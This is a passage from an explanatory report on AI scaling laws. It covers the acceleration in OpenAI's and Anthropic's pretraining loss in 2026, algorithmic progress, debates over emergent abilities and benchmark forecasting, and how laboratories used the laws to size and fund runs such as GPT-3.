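| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 |

A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a typical probability of 37%. At 0.761 the figure is 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the OpenAI series for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They left out the internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*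 (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from 4 to 10.

The earlier slope of 0.022 averages a sudden drop and a long plateau. Most of the fall before 2026 came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, whose level OpenAI did not reach again until GPT-5.5 in 2026. Part of the sharp fall in 2026 therefore only brought loss back to a level OpenAI had already reached with a bigger model. Measured by the lowest loss among released models, loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and 0.067 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. The second rate is still about four times the first, but that ratio is at the low end of METR's range.

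Anthropic's curve has a different shape.

| Anthropic model | Date | Loss on Anthropic's test text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 to February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
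| Unreleased internal models | August, September and November 2026 | 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225 |

机器之心 describes the curve as clearly steeper in 2026, and the released models give this some support. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by about 0.031 a year if Fable 5.2 dates from September, as 机器之心 reports, or by about 0.022 if it dates from 9 November, the release date Epoch AI records. Including the internal models makes the fall look steeper still, but it distorts the timing, because only the 2026 part of the curve has internal models and a model enters the curve months earlier if Anthropic dates it from internal use instead of release. Techkoll reports that, in METR's judgement, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

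Techkoll also repeats METR's warning that the two series use different test sets and so aren't directly comparable. Still, loss fell by 23% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and by 24% from Claude 1 to Fable 5.2, which suggests that the two companies made about the same proportional progress over nearly the same period. Anthropic's loss fell fairly steadily, while OpenAI's fell mostly at the start and end of the period.

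### Why OpenAI's loss fell so fast

The uneven timing fits an explanation that the pseudonymous forum writer gw (2026) offers in *gw's Shortform*. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary research all at once, and had a large stock of unused computing power for several bigger runs in quick succession. The breakpoint in METR's graph falls close to March 2026, the approximate date of a model code-named Spud. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research producing results together. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs last three or four months, and gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2, so there was time for another scale-up. gw doesn't claim to have proved this explanation but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR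 for leaving it out.

Could extra compute alone have produced the fall? OpenAI's chart plots loss against date, and the machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka (2026), who reads it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as proof that pretraining never stalled, says he would still love to see the same plot against training compute. Without it, only a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that methods had not changed since GPT-4, and that the part of the loss above the irreducible loss $E$ falls with the exponent of 0.155 from DeepMind's formula. The compute needed to get from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's is then

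$$\left(\frac{0.91 - E}{0.761 - E}\right)^{1/0.155}$$

times GPT-4's. The answer depends almost entirely on $E$, which nobody outside OpenAI can estimate for this code.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | about 18 times |
| 0.60 | about 70 times |
| 0.65 | about 240 times |
| 0.68 | about 840 times |

Epoch AI estimates that compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have grown about 370 times between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. If $E$ is below about 0.66, a laboratory that kept up with this trend could have reached a loss of 0.761 without better methods. If $E$ is higher, better methods must have contributed. Pachocki expects OpenAI's models to enter the range from 0.68 to 0.70. That would rule out an $E$ above 0.68, but $E$ could still be above or below 0.66.

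OpenAI gives better methods much of the credit. According to the overfeed.news summary, Pachocki said that a "similar avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as soon as 2027, which implies that he thinks one has just happened. This is compatible with gw's account, in which the methods were real but had piled up over two years. For forecasting, it matters whether the gains came from a backlog, which can be used up only once, or from a faster rate of discovery, which might continue.

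Discovery should be faster if AI systems are now doing a large share of the research. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI research by AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

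That assessment is also weak evidence about loss, because it estimates progress from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Another forum writer, nostalgebraist, notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on that index sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning and AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 may be the same one-time gain arriving later. If so, it would hardly appear in the loss, since Kaplan reports that large-scale reinforcement learning raised capabilities a great deal and left loss almost unchanged. The best evidence for AI-assisted research as the main cause comes from Anthropic, but the sharpest fall in loss is at OpenAI, which counts a little against that explanation. The account by gw explains more of the details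 of OpenAI's curve, including the plateau.

Some of the acceleration could also come from the way OpenAI measures loss. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the new tokeniser split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, each token would cover more text, and an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. Without a correction, this would hide real progress in 2024, making the plateau look too flat and exaggerating the contrast with 2026, but it could not produce the fall within 2026.

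A more serious objection is that the test set consists of code. Newer models train on more code than older ones, so their loss on code might fall faster than their loss on other text. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested something close to this on 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He measured their pretrained versions' losses on web text, code and miscellaneous text, all newer than the models' training data, and adjusted for differences in tokenisers. The losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and he concludes that using code as the test set doesn't matter much. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's models, whose training mix is unknown, could behave differently.

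Another reason to doubt the fall in OpenAI's loss is that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index shows a matching break in trend. In a research note of 5 December, described by Techkoll, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Progress in that skill could have raised benchmark scores while loss stood still, and the shares of improvement that OpenAI's models got from lower loss and from better use of tokens may have changed over time. If they are right, the missing break in the indices is no reason to think the fall in loss is an artefact. Their explanation is a hypothesis, and METR reviewed the note less thoroughly than its reports.

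### A new recipe moves the curve

Anthropic's figures are harder to explain by a burst of extra compute. Sam McCandlish, another author of the 2020 laws and now Anthropic's chief architect, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, many of them much less. Loss fell by 15% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Fable 5.2, which would take about 26 times the compute with the 2020 exponent and unchanged methods. At that ratio, if Fable 5.2 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have used less than $4 \times 10^{24}$, a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4. That seems too little for a leading model of mid-2024, unless its methods were already much better than GPT-4's. According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that algorithmic progress has become the main source of growth in capabilities.

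A scaling law describes one recipe: a type of network, a body of text, a way of preparing it and a set of training methods. Suppose a better recipe does the work of $k$ times as much compute. The law becomes

$$L = E + a(kC)^{-\alpha} = E + \left(ak^{-\alpha}\right)C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent is the same, but the coefficient is smaller, which lowers the whole curve. A laboratory can account for this by training a new set of small models whenever it changes its training recipe. OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 worked because the small models used the same methods as the large one. The points in the OpenAI and Anthropic series come from many different recipes, so no single curve fitted in 2020 or 2022 could have predicted them.

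Anson Ho and colleagues estimated how fast training recipes improve in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 on standard test texts and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which a model's effective size and data grow with its publication year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 45-fold over the 44 months between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, with a range of about 9-fold to 450-fold. They also found that growth in compute contributed more than better algorithms to the overall improvement over the period they studied.

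Their rate makes gw's account of OpenAI easier to test. At the central estimate, two years of progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of eight. Under the 2020 exponent, that would lower loss by about 10% at fixed compute. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Less than four times as much compute would explain the difference, although it would take more if the irreducible loss is high. A two-year backlog of improvements and a moderate increase in compute could therefore explain most of the fall without any acceleration in research.

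Improvements are easiest to see when the target stays fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, participants train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on the same eight chips. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes how the record fell from 45 minutes in 2024 to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, about 19 times as fast. The last 20% reduction came from many small changes, one of which saved about three seconds. Some of the changes make the chips work faster without reducing the amount of computation, and according to the write-up, not everything will carry over to larger models.

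Adding better methods to a scaling law is difficult because a compute saving measured on small models may not hold for large ones. Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that new designs moved the curve without changing its slope, in which case the saving would hold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for the Transformer, the most important innovation of the period. When the researchers tested individual improvements on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold saving, compared with the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues' rate implies for 2012 to 2023. Most of the gap closed when they compared Transformers with the older LSTMs at several sizes, because the two had different exponents and the Transformer's advantage kept growing with compute. A small experiment can therefore badly underestimate a new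 method, and a forecaster who tests today's methods only on small models doesn't know which of them will also gain a growing advantage.

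## Benchmark studies: what a predicted loss says about ability

A laboratory that correctly predicts its next model's loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. Loss is an average over a lot of text, and a skill such as arithmetic affects very little of that text, so the skill can change a lot while the average barely changes. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) described this problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* and drew policy conclusions from it. The team worked at Anthropic and included Kaplan, McCandlish and Henighan, who had helped establish the scaling laws at OpenAI.

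### Smooth loss and sudden skills

GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit addition problems right. The model with 13 billion parameters got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Loss followed a power law over the same range of sizes. Someone who had tested only the smaller models could have predicted the full model's loss well, but would have had little reason to expect it to get most of the sums right.

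Gopher's scores on the MMLU exam questions followed a similar pattern. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared loss to a seasonal average of the weather and specific skills to the weather on a single day, which is harder to predict. They had no count of how often skills appear suddenly, but in their experience it happened in a minority of tasks and was "not especially rare".

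A skill can also go unnoticed because nobody thinks to test for it. To show this, the team asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend, a use the team considers wrong. Nobody had trained the models for the task, but accuracy rose with size, and a model with 52 billion parameters reached 63%. COMPAS, a program built to score defendants' risk, reached 66%. When the description included race, the model's false alarm rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

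Ganguli and colleagues concluded that predictable loss makes large models a safer investment, so more companies will build and release them, while unpredictable skills make the consequences hard to foresee. They advised developers to attack their own models before release to find harmful behaviour (red teaming), and to publish their methods. They wanted governments to pay for computing power for academic researchers, monitor what released systems can do, and support independent audits. Most of this advice is about testing finished models, which makes sense if tests on small models may not show what a large one will do.

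### Abilities that appear at a certain size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, June 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, the score stays near chance until the model reaches a certain size, then rises well above chance. The table gives some of the paper's examples, with the smallest model in each family that showed the ability.

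| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | $8.9 \times 10^{19}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on maths problems | LaMDA | 68 billion | $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ |
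| Answering questions designed to invite false answers | Gopher | 280 billion | $5.0 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ |

The last task shows that a flat trend can mislead. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given a single worked example, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Chinchilla failed too. Google's PaLM then succeeded at 540 billion parameters without the design change OpenAI had proposed.

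A forecaster can't assume, however, that the next model family will gain an ability at the size shown in the table. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 and a LaMDA model with 137 billion did not. They suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons.

### How scoring can create a jump

Many of these tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such scoring can make steady improvement look like a jump.

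Suppose a task has 10 steps, a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and errors in different steps are independent. The model completes the task with probability $p^{10}$. Suppose also that the loss on each step, $-\log p$, halves with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Compute | Loss per step | Chance of getting a step right | Average steps right out of 10 | Chance of completing the task |
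|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 45% | 4.5 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.40 | 67% | 6.7 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 82% | 8.2 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 9.0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 9.5 | 61% |

The loss follows an exact power law and the model gets steadily better at each step, but the share of tasks it completes is close to zero in the first two rows and then rises rapidly. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. The model in the first row completes about one task in 3,000, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 tasks.

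The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's addition look less sudden. If each answer has three digits and errors are independent, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to getting each digit right about 22%, 43% and 93% of the time. That is still a large improvement, but the last two models differ in size by a factor of 13, with no scores for sizes in between.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested the idea on GPT-3 models by asking them to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When they counted how many tokens in each answer needed correcting, instead of how many answers were entirely right, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

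They also looked at the abilities Wei had labelled emergent in BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the cases appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gave credit only if the model put its highest probability on the correct option. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the correct answer. The researchers also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly.

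### What the scoring argument leaves open

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued only that some reported emergent abilities seemed to come from the analysis, and they said explicitly that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. They could not run the same tests on Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM because those models were private.

Wei and colleagues had already considered strict scoring in 2022 and called it "at best an incomplete explanation". On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were no better than guessing. This supports the scoring argument, but it did not let them predict the model size at which scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that abilities emerged on classification tasks, which have no long answers that could be partly right.

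The computer scientist Tianshi Li made a similar objection about timing in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* She said the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict when a score will rise abruptly, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable. In the worked example, a forecaster could predict the later rows from the first three. For a real task, however, nobody knows in advance how many steps matter, whether the errors are independent, or how fast the loss on that task will fall, and the average loss on web text doesn't provide this information.

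Alex Tamkin of Anthropic told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even with one-step predictions or continuous scores. If so, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain every jump. Michaud and colleagues theorize that a model learns separate skills one by one, which would allow for real jumps. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo called this a very interesting hypothesis. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still called the suddenness of emergent abilities contested.

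Jason Wei replied that for abilities like arithmetic, only the right answer matters. A program with one faulty line may not run, so its user cares about the last column of the table above. The gradual measures are still better for forecasting, because they show progress before a model can complete the task, but someone deciding whether a model is useful or dangerous has to convert them into whole tasks completed.

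### From loss to a benchmark score

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta made this conversion in two steps for Llama 3. Meta first related training compute to the loss on the correct answers to a multiple-choice benchmark, then used an S-shaped curve to turn that loss into the share of questions answered correctly. To forecast a large model's score, a researcher extends the first relationship to the planned compute, then uses the S-shaped curve to convert the predicted loss into a score.

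The method uses loss on the benchmark itself, so it doesn't assume that average loss on web text tracks the skill being tested. But errors in the two curves add up. If a score changes by 2 percentage points for every 0.01 of loss, for example, a forecast that misses the loss by 0.03 misses the score by 6 points, even if the second curve is perfect. The method is also hard to apply to tests without a fixed list of answers. Many different programs can solve a coding problem, and the probability a model gives to one of them is weak evidence of whether the program it writes will work.

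Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* that predicting a multiple-choice score requires knowing how the probabilities of both the correct and wrong answers change with scale. For example, a small model might give the correct option a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong option 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.05 and 0.06. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer (3.0 instead of 3.9), but it picks the wrong option.

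The researchers measured how much this matters using five families of open models and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the models' results correlated with their training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the correlation between compute and the probability of the correct answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When they counted only the probability given to the listed options, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to 40%. Scoring answers as right or wrong lowered it further.

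The Brier score, which had removed the jumps in the 2023 study, did not restore the lost correlation. Scoring with partial credit can therefore make a curve look smooth without making individual questions predictable. These correlations are for single questions, however, and a benchmark's average can still be predictable because many of the irregularities cancel out.

Averages over several benchmarks should be easier still to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found clearer trends after combining dozens of benchmarks than on individual tasks. Averaging helps because independent errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks are each off by about 15 points, and the errors are independent, their average is off by only about 3. The forecaster then knows roughly how good the model will be overall, but not which tasks it will do well on, and so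 can't tell whether it will have a particular dangerous skill.

### Fitting scores directly

By 2025, many researchers considered benchmark scores too noisy to predict from compute, and Krajewski and colleagues cite Lourie and colleagues (2025) among those who had called them unreliable. Krajewski's team, at Apple, disagreed. They skipped the loss and fitted the score itself:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

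$Q$ is the share of questions answered correctly, adjusted on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each benchmark. The formula has the same form as the one OpenAI used to predict GPT-4's coding results. It also describes the 10-step example exactly, because the negative logarithm of $p^{10}$ is ten times the loss per step. In both cases the negative logarithm of the score follows a power law, so the score follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, and then leveling off.

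The study covered twelve benchmarks and 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For the main test, the team fitted the formula to models trained at 20 tokens per parameter with at most $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, then used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

| Benchmark | Average error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.5 |
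| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 0.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 1.7 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 3.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6 |
| Average of all twelve | 2.0 |

These predictions are good, and the team found that they beat the two-step method on the same runs. But they extrapolate only 6.7 times in compute, which is about 14 months of growth at the fivefold yearly rate that Epoch AI estimates for frontier training compute. The largest runs also used roughly 1/500 of GPT-4's estimated compute.

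The team left out results less than 5 points above chance because they varied too much. This is a sensible way to get a stable fit, but the formula can then predict how an ability will improve only after it has begun to show. On GPT-3's addition test, a similar rule would have excluded every model below 13 billion parameters, leaving only one result from which to predict the 80% score.

The formula also assumes that a model with unlimited compute would answer every question correctly. Some benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly marked questions, so the team offers a version with a maximum score below 100%. Another version includes the number of attempts a model gets at each coding problem, since a model that fails on its first try may succeed on its tenth. On coding results held out from the fit, that version's predictions were off by 2.8 points on average.

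### What a given amount of compute can achieve

Apple's runs used one training method and no post-training, whereas the models people use come from many laboratories with different methods. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore asked how high a score a laboratory can expect to reach after post-training, given the compute it uses for pretraining.

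They gathered results for thousands of open models released between 2022 and 2026. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of models should fall below at any level of pretraining compute. They used 98% instead of the best score so that a few unusual models would not determine the curve. The table gives each curve's height at $10^{24}$ FLOP.

| Benchmark | Attainable score |
|---|---|
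| IFEval (following instructions) | 83% |
| BBH (varied difficult tasks) | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 54% |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% |

To test whether the curves hold over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is limited evidence of a good fit, because a curve set far too high, with every model below it, would also miss by only 2 points. Even a flat line that ignored compute missed by an average of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, against 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. A separate measure that also penalises curves for being too high favours the S-shape more clearly. The test periods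 were only about three months long, and the researchers compared models only within the range of compute they had already seen, so the test covers later models but not larger amounts of compute.

For models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. Forecasts based on the early results would have greatly underestimated what small models could eventually achieve in mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the attainable score for models of the same size rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept an advantage.

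The gap between pretrained and post-trained models also varies by subject. On MMLU-Pro, pretrained models were close to the attainable score, but in mathematics and instruction following they were far below it. Pretraining compute alone is therefore a better guide to what a model knows than to how well it will solve problems after further training.

### GPT-4o and o3

Two OpenAI models show how much post-training can add. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss on OpenAI's code, about 0.90. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. These scores fit the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, although Epoch AI's own table lists o3 at 147.

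Scores on the index are meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at its medium setting, scores 150. The improvement from GPT-4o to o3 was about as large as the gap between those two models, although OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed. Epoch AI estimates that the best score among models without reasoning training rises by about 6 points a year. At that rate, the improvement would have taken more than three years, but OpenAI made it in 11 months.

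Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. When OpenAI released o3, it said it had used ten times as much compute for this training as before and had also increased how much the model reasons before answering. The pretraining loss can't reflect either change because it measures a pretrained model's immediate guess at each token. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not reduce perplexity.

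The losses may be nearly equal because o3 started from GPT-4o or a close relative, in which case the comparison comes close to measuring the effect of post-training alone. In *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, AI Futures Project guesses, from outside the company, that OpenAI makes its reasoning models by giving existing pretrained models more training.

OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning also improves steadily with more compute, so forecasters may eventually be able to use a separate curve for it. Without that curve, a forecaster who ranked OpenAI's early 2025 models by loss would have put GPT-4.5, with a loss of 0.876, well ahead of o3. Epoch AI lists o3 as the best reasoning model on its index when o3 was released.

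## How laboratories used the laws to size and fund training runs

Laboratories used the 2020 scaling laws to decide how large a model to train and on how much text, and to persuade people to pay for the run. Research papers document the design decisions fairly well, but the funding decisions are harder to trace because most of the evidence comes from court exhibits, testimony and executives' recollections.

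### GPT-3 and the 2020 rule

GPT-3 is the clearest case. Its paper's contributions list credits Kaplan and McCandlish with having "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and with using scaling laws to guide decisions about model size and data. This is strong evidence because the 31 people who built the model signed the paper within months of the laws' publication.

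Brown and colleagues also write that, because of the 2020 analysis, they trained "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". They compare a smaller GPT-3 model with RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 model with 355 million parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 5,600 per parameter. The smaller GPT-3 model used about the same compute, with more than seven times the parameters and less than a sixth of the tokens. The full GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter.

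The laws influenced smaller choices too. Kaplan and colleagues had found that a Transformer's proportions hardly affect its loss, so the GPT-3 team chose widths and depths that spread the work evenly across its chips. The team had also prepared about 500 billion tokens of text, more than the run needed, so it could favour the sources it considered best. It went through Wikipedia more than three times and used less than half of its general web text.

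GPT-3 also shows why a laboratory wants to get the plan right before training starts. A bug in the filtering program left passages from some benchmarks in the training text, and by the time the team noticed, retraining the model would have cost too much.

However, OpenAI did not follow the 2020 rule exactly. Extrapolated to GPT-3's compute of $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the rule gives a model of about 310 billion parameters trained on about 170 billion tokens. GPT-3 has little more than half as many parameters and was trained on nearly twice as much text. Brown and colleagues don't explain the difference, but it probably lowered GPT-3's loss. According to the Chinchilla formula with its corrected constants, a laboratory that split compute optimally between parameters and tokens could have reached GPT-3's loss with about 60% of GPT-3's compute, and the 310-billion-parameter model's loss with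 about a third.

At 20 tokens per parameter, the 2022 rule would have given, for the same compute,

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{3.14 \times 10^{23}}{120}} \approx 51 \text{ billion}, \qquad D = 20N \approx 1 \text{ trillion}$$

To make the best use of GPT-3's compute, OpenAI would have needed twice as much text as it had prepared. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* projects that a model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, which would take about 12 times GPT-3's compute.

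### Larger models on the same amount of text

Over the next two years, other laboratories built larger models but mostly still trained them on about 300 billion tokens of text. In the table, the best size assumes 20 tokens per parameter. The last column uses the corrected Chinchilla constants to estimate what fraction of the compute used would have reached the same loss with the best split between model size and text.

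| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Best size for the compute | Share of compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 51 billion | about 60% |
| Jurassic-1 (AI21 Labs, 2021) | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 52 billion | about 60% |
| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 65 billion | about 50% |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 85 billion | about 35% |
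| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | about 780 billion | 1.4 | 145 billion | about 60% |

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the constant 300 billion tokens as in line with the 2020 advice to put most new compute into model size. But several laboratories went further than that advice. Megatron-Turing NLG used 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. Under the 2020 rule, that increase corresponds to about 2.1 times the parameters and 1.3 times the tokens, but its developers used three times the parameters and slightly fewer tokens. They may have been copying GPT-3's recipe, or competing on parameter count, the figure usually quoted at the time. The 2020 paper lent credibility to very large models, but its formula alone does not explain the pattern in the table.

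PaLM departs from the pattern, using eight times GPT-3's compute with about 3.1 times the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens. That is close to the equal growth in parameters and tokens that DeepMind recommended, though GPT-3's ratio of tokens to parameters was very low to begin with.

### The investment argument

A laboratory that wants to train a model ten times larger than any before it must persuade funders to pay for a run that might fail. Bowman (2023) argues in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that a scaling-law forecast makes them easier to persuade. For GPT-4, the small models used for forecasting together took about 0.1% of the resources of the final run. At that rate, a team proposing a $100 million run can test its forecast for about $100,000 and tell its funders what loss the model should reach.

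The laws predict a model's loss, but funders are paying for its abilities. Bowman says that a laboratory investing in a larger model is "buying a mystery box", since it can be confident of getting valuable new abilities without knowing which ones. Users didn't discover that GPT-3 could reason step by step until several months after its release, so nobody could have included that ability in a business plan. The case for investing therefore depends on past experience that a lower loss has usually brought abilities people will pay for, which the laws don't guarantee.

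GPT-4.5 shows how the argument can fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI discontinued the model even though its technical improvements were consistent with the scaling laws. A funder who relied only on the loss forecast would have been disappointed with the product even though the forecast was accurate.

Three sources link the scaling laws to the growth of AI investment, but none identifies a particular decision, so they are weaker evidence than the records of a company that invested. Bowman calls the laws "a major driving factor" in the surge of research and investment. Bowman was working partly at Anthropic and so was well placed to know how laboratories justify their budgets, but the source cited for the claim is a 2022 paper by Ganguli and colleagues, who include several of the laws' discoverers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model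 evaluations* (2026) goes further, calling faith in the laws "largely responsible" for the explosion in AI capital investment, but only as background to a study of benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* more cautiously describes the laws as useful guidance that has informed major investment decisions.

### What Microsoft's records show

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is unusually well documented because two court cases forced the release of internal records. One was an antitrust case against Google, and the other was Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which went to trial in 2026.

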